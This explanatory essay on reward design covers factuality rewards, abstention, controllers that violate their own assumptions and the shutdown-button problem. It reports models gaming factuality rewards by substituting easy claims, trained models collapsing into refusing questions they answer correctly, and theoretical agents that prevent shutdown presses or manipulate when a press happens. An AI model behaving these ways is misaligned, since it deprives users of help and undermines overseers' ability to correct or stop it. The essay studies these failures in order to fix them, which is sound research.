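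Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, rewarded the share of claims that have support. They report that optimising for factuality alone taught the model to give much shorter and less detailed answers, since it is easier to state one correct fact than fifty. To counter this, they designed a reward with three parts:

F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

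T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that have support. The first part rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance. The table shows the effect of each part on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
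|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

In this comparison, rewarding precision alone did not make the answers less detailed. This may be because the 1 in the denominator, which is there to prevent division by zero, also lowers the reward most for short answers. An empty answer has F = 0 and T = 0, so it gets 0, whereas the implication reward would give it 1. An answer with one supported claim gets 0.5, and one with fifty gets 0.98.

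The model's answers did lose detail in an earlier training stage that didn't use that formula. In that stage, the model learned from whichever of ten sampled answers had the highest precision, and its supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

Once silence was no longer rewarded, the model scored well by replacing hard claims with easy ones. When a model in an early experiment was asked who Leon Wildes is, it answered that he is an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. A checker of individual claims cannot detect this substitution, because every claim is supported. The detail term made the problem worse, because general facts also count as detail. The relevance term corrected it, and the paper's main model uses no detail term.

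### Paying less for silence

Subtracting 1 from every payoff of the implication reward changes none of its slopes but makes the problem easier to see. Silence and a supported claim then both earn 0, while an unsupported claim earns -1, so the policy gains nothing by making a supported claim instead of staying silent.

The obvious fix is to reward a correct answer more than silence. A common scheme gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for silence and -λ for a wrong answer. If an answer is correct with probability c, the slope for answering is c - λ(1 - c), which is positive when c exceeds λ/(1 + λ), known as Chow's threshold. In the claims example, c is 0.6, so training encourages claims when λ = 1 (a threshold of 0.5) and discourages them when λ = 4.5 (a threshold of 0.82).

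The right reward for abstaining is hard to find by trial and error. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* reports that, on multiple-choice medical questions, a 2-billion-parameter model never abstained when the reward for abstaining was -0.5 and always abstained when it was 0.3. With the same reward of 0.3, a different, 4-billion-parameter model abstained on 41% of the questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. *KARL* (2026) concludes that existing methods with explicit rewards for abstaining reduce false answers but still make models refuse too often.

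*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets the reward for refusing separately for each question. Before this training starts, an earlier version of the model that cannot abstain answers each question to estimate p, how often it is right. The reward for refusing is then 1 - p, so answering is rewarded more when p is above one half. A second term lowers the reward for refusing when the model refuses too much across a batch and raises it when the model refuses too little. Because p comes from a fixed earlier version, the model can't increase its reward for refusing by getting worse at the question.

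Even a scheme with the right incentives can end in silence. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, proved that under certain conditions, gradient training with the payoffs 1, 0 and -λ drifts towards refusing every question, including questions that the model would profit from answering. Three conditions have to hold together:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
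- Abstaining is an action that the model samples during training.
- The decisions for different questions depend on shared parameters.

The cause resembles the corner effect. Suppose the model gets half of the questions right 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. With λ = 4.5, an attempt gains 0.45 points on average on an easy question and loses 3.4 on a hard one. Training therefore lowers any parameter that raises the chance of answering equally on all questions, and the model stops answering the easy questions too. If each question had its own parameter, the model would come close to applying Chow's threshold to each one.

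Unlike in the experiment with biographies, the KL penalty does little here to hold the model back. If p is the probability of answering, the sigmoid multiplies the gradients of both the reward and the KL penalty by p(1 - p), so they shrink together as p approaches 0. In the example, with a penalty weight of 0.01, they would balance only once the log-odds of answering had fallen by almost 150. Meanwhile the average reward rises from a negative value towards 0, so the training curve looks like progress.

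Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using a mixture of trivia questions on which answering everything loses points. On 500 held-out questions that the smaller model usually gets right, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When forced to answer these questions, it still got 94% to 97% right. In a control run where the hard questions did not contribute to the reward gradient, the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the model to stop answering the easy ones.

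In a single run, the larger model also stopped answering within ten steps, but it recovered after more than 6,000. In both models, the first word of the output determined whether the model answered or refused, and nobody has tested whether free-text refusals collapse the same way. Two earlier projects used λ = 1 and did not end in runaway refusal. Che and colleagues suggest that answering everything probably did not lose points on their training data.

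The training method can also change the penalty. GRPO, a widely used method, samples a group of outputs for each question and divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If only one output in a group of 16 attempts an answer, its scaled reward is about 3.9 when the answer is right and -3.9 when it is wrong, whatever λ is. This moves Chow's threshold to one half. With λ = 4.5, training would encourage answers to questions the model gets right 60% of the time, although the scheme was meant to discourage them.

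Che and colleagues propose fixing this by taking the premise out of the policy's control. During training, the model must answer every question and report how confident it is. A threshold on this confidence determines whether the user sees the answer, but only after training. The score for a confidence report is 1 minus its squared error, where the true value is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

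A model can also exploit this score by always answering wrongly and reporting a confidence of 0. It then scores 1, whereas a model that is right 40% of the time and reports 0.4 scores 0.76 on average. The full reward therefore adds a bonus for correct answers. The bonus needs a weight above 1 for greater accuracy to increase the reward in every case, and the experiments used 2. For the smaller model, the share of questions answered after thresholding rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A separate linear readout from the model's internal state supplied the confidence, so the result may not carry over to confidence that a model states in words.

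### Controllers that break their own assumptions

Engineers can also use reactive synthesis to generate a controller automatically from a logical specification. The specification usually has the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, the controller meets its guarantees". An algorithm searches for a strategy that satisfies it however the environment behaves. The search doesn't use gradients, but it still accepts a strategy that satisfies the specification by making the environment violate the assumptions.

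*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises to win a match if no player on the team is injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player shortly before the end.

Their technical example is a controller that must grant every request in the next time step. The assumptions are that requests keep coming forever and that the environment never repeats a request before receiving a grant. A controller that never grants anything satisfies the specification, because after the first request the environment has to break one of the assumptions, either by making another request or by stopping.

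Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, found the same behaviour in the output of an existing tool, slugs. A robot and a moving obstacle share a maze of six cells. The robot has to keep visiting two of the corners, on the assumption that the obstacle keeps visiting the other two. The robot is meant to wait for the obstacle to pass and then move on. Under the strategy from slugs, the robot waits until the obstacle has left its first corner, then parks there for good. The obstacle can never return to that corner, so the assumption is false and the robot no longer has to visit anything.

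Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- *Rank the outcomes.* The plain specification treats every outcome as equally good except the one where the assumptions hold and the guarantees fail. One can instead rank outcomes with the guarantees met above all others. The controller then has a reason to meet them whenever it can, but breaking the assumptions still ranks above failing while they hold.
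- *Fix the order of violations.* Some methods require the controller to keep certain guarantees until the environment has broken a matching assumption. Bloem and colleagues show that this excludes the controller that grants nothing, but only while the deadline is the next time step. If the rule only says "eventually", the controller never breaks it at any particular moment, and the loophole returns.
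- *Use only assumptions that the controller cannot break.* A tool can check this by swapping the roles and asking whether the environment can always keep its assumptions, whatever the controller does. This is the inheritance test in another setting, and Bloem and colleagues consider it a rather strong condition.
- *Keep the assumptions achievable.* Majumdar and colleagues require that at every point in a run, the environment can still go on to fulfil its assumptions. In the maze, their algorithm produces the intended strategy. Its cost grows with the size of the problem at the same rate as that of the standard algorithm.

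The last requirement concerns what could still happen as well as what did happen. Majumdar and colleagues point out that no condition on individual runs can express it, so rewording the rule can't add it to the specification. Similarly, if a checker rewards finished outputs one at a time and detects only that the premise was false, it can't distinguish a premise that the policy prevented from one that was never going to be true.

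*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) generalises this idea to a hierarchy of cooperation levels. At the top, the controller can ensure both the assumptions and the guarantees by itself. Lower down, it ensures the guarantees whenever the assumptions hold and leaves the environment able to satisfy them. Lower still, it can ensure neither, but it and the environment can achieve both together. The paper's method builds a controller that always works at the highest level available and moves to a higher one if the environment's behaviour allows it. In the worst case, the method takes doubly exponential time in the length of the specification, as does the standard method for such specifications.

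### The shutdown button

The command "if someone presses the button, shut down" has the same form. An agent can satisfy it by shutting down when someone presses the button, or by ensuring that nobody presses it. Work on this case is theoretical and uses small mathematical models.

Here the pressure on the premise comes from the agent's other goals, which it can usually pursue better while it is running. If the agent always shuts down after a press, c is 1 and the premise slope, 1 - c, is 0, so a reward for obeying the rule would give it no reason to prevent a press. Preventing the press would still count as obeying the rule.

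*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) analyses this with an agent that maximises a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. The agent takes a first action, observes whether someone has pressed the shutdown button, and takes a second action. If nobody has pressed it, the agent's utility comes from its normal task. If someone has, the agent gets a fixed utility s for shutting down and less for anything else.

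The difficulty is choosing s. In an invented example, the agent's default first action leads to a normal value of 10 and a 50% chance of a press. Two alternative actions each reduce the normal value to 9.

| First action | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 50% | 5 + 0.5s |
| Makes a press less likely | 10% | 8.1 + 0.1s |
| Makes a press more likely | 90% | 0.9 + 0.9s |

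The agent prefers to make a press less likely if s is below 7.75 and more likely if s is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove that such limits exist in general. As it gets easier for the agent to influence the press, the safe range narrows until only s = 10 is left. A fixed s also stops being right once the agent's prospects change.

### Utility indifference

Utility indifference, a technique from Stuart Armstrong, recalculates the payoff for every first action. It adds a correction to the shutdown utility:

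correction = expected normal utility if nobody presses - expected shutdown utility if someone does

Both cases then have the same expected utility. In the example, the default action is worth 10 with or without a press, and each alternative is worth 9. The agent chooses the default action and will not give up even a little utility to change the chance of a press. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down.

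Soares and colleagues found two serious faults in this solution. The first is that the agent has no reason to keep its ability to shut down. Suppose it writes software for heavy machinery and could make the machines stop safely when someone presses the button. If adding this feature takes any time, the agent won't do it. A worse shutdown lowers the shutdown utility, but the correction rises by the same amount and cancels the loss. Indifference thus removes the agent's incentive to influence the premise (the button press) but doesn't motivate it to make the consequent (the shutdown) work. The Arbital article *Utility indifference* lists preserving the switch among the technique's aims.

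The other fault is that the agent can gain by choosing when the press happens. With the correction, it maximises its expected normal utility given that nobody presses the button. Suppose a coin toss will bring 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. If it arranges for tails to trigger the button, heads is the only case without a press, so its expected utility given no press is 10, even though heads is no more likely than before. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news.

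The conditional probability of "black" given "raven" has the same weakness. A model can still raise it by making "raven" less likely where "black" is unlikely, although making "raven" less likely everywhere no longer helps.

Soares and colleagues think that having the agent reason about what its actions would cause might repair the second fault. They consider the first harder to repair because the technique depends on compensating the agent. Defining a safe shutdown is another open problem. For example, an agent in charge of a half-finished building might endanger people by stopping all the machines at once.

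### Evaluating actions as if the premise were fixed

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove the incentive by changing how the agent evaluates its actions. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence on it could easily do harm. One example is the preferences of a recommendation system's users. The system can do well either by finding what people like or by making their tastes more predictable.

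An action can affect the reward along several causal paths. A path-specific objective counts only the paths that don't run through a delicate variable, which is one the agent should have no incentive to influence. To evaluate an action, the method predicts its consequences with that variable set to the value it would have had under a default action, so the agent earns no reward by influencing it.

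A path-specific objective resembles a stop-gradient on the premise: in both cases, the premise still affects the result, but the learner gets no credit for changing it. A stop-gradient fixes the premise at its current value, whereas a path-specific objective fixes it at the value it would have under the default action.

In the button example, if every action is evaluated with the default 50% chance of a press, the default action is worth 5 + 0.5s and both alternatives are worth 4.5 + 0.5s, so the default is best for every value of s. The coin arrangement gains nothing either, because the evaluation ignores its effect on the button. The ability to shut down keeps its value, weighted by the default chance of a press, just as a stop-gradient leaves the consequent gradient at a. But that weight is very small if a press is very unlikely by default.

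Farquhar and colleagues identify several limits:

- The agent has no reason to influence the delicate variable, but no reason to avoid influencing it either. It may still change the variable as a side effect of something else. Updates to shared parameters leave the same gap when training uses a stop-gradient.
- The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to do harm. They say that proving this for a given system is an open challenge.
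- Apart from effects within a single time step, experiments can't determine these path-specific effects, so the method needs a causal model of the environment.

### Slopes and foresight

A planning agent predicts how each available action would change the premise and compares the results. Gradient descent instead follows the slope at the current parameters, even if a better outcome lies in another direction.

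In the claims example, complete silence and perfect accuracy both earn 1, so a planner that could choose any a and c would choose silence if checking facts took any effort. A gradient learner that starts at (0.8, 0.6), with both sides equally easy to change, moves towards perfect accuracy without ever evaluating complete silence.

The reverse happens with the payoffs 1, 0 and -λ. A planner given its true chance of being right on each question answers every question for which that chance is above Chow's threshold. In the experiments by Che and colleagues, the gradient learner stopped answering such questions, although answering them would have given a higher payoff.

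Gradient learners and planners need different remedies. Changing the relative strength of the pushes toward a true consequent and a false premise, or how fast those pushes fade, can lead a gradient learner to the consequent even if a false premise would earn the same reward. A planner, like the search in reactive synthesis, can choose the false premise regardless of the path that leads there. A stop-gradient does not prevent this either, because it changes only the training updates, not the reward the planner predicts. A path-specific objective changes the predicted reward, so it can remove the planner's incentive to make the premise false.
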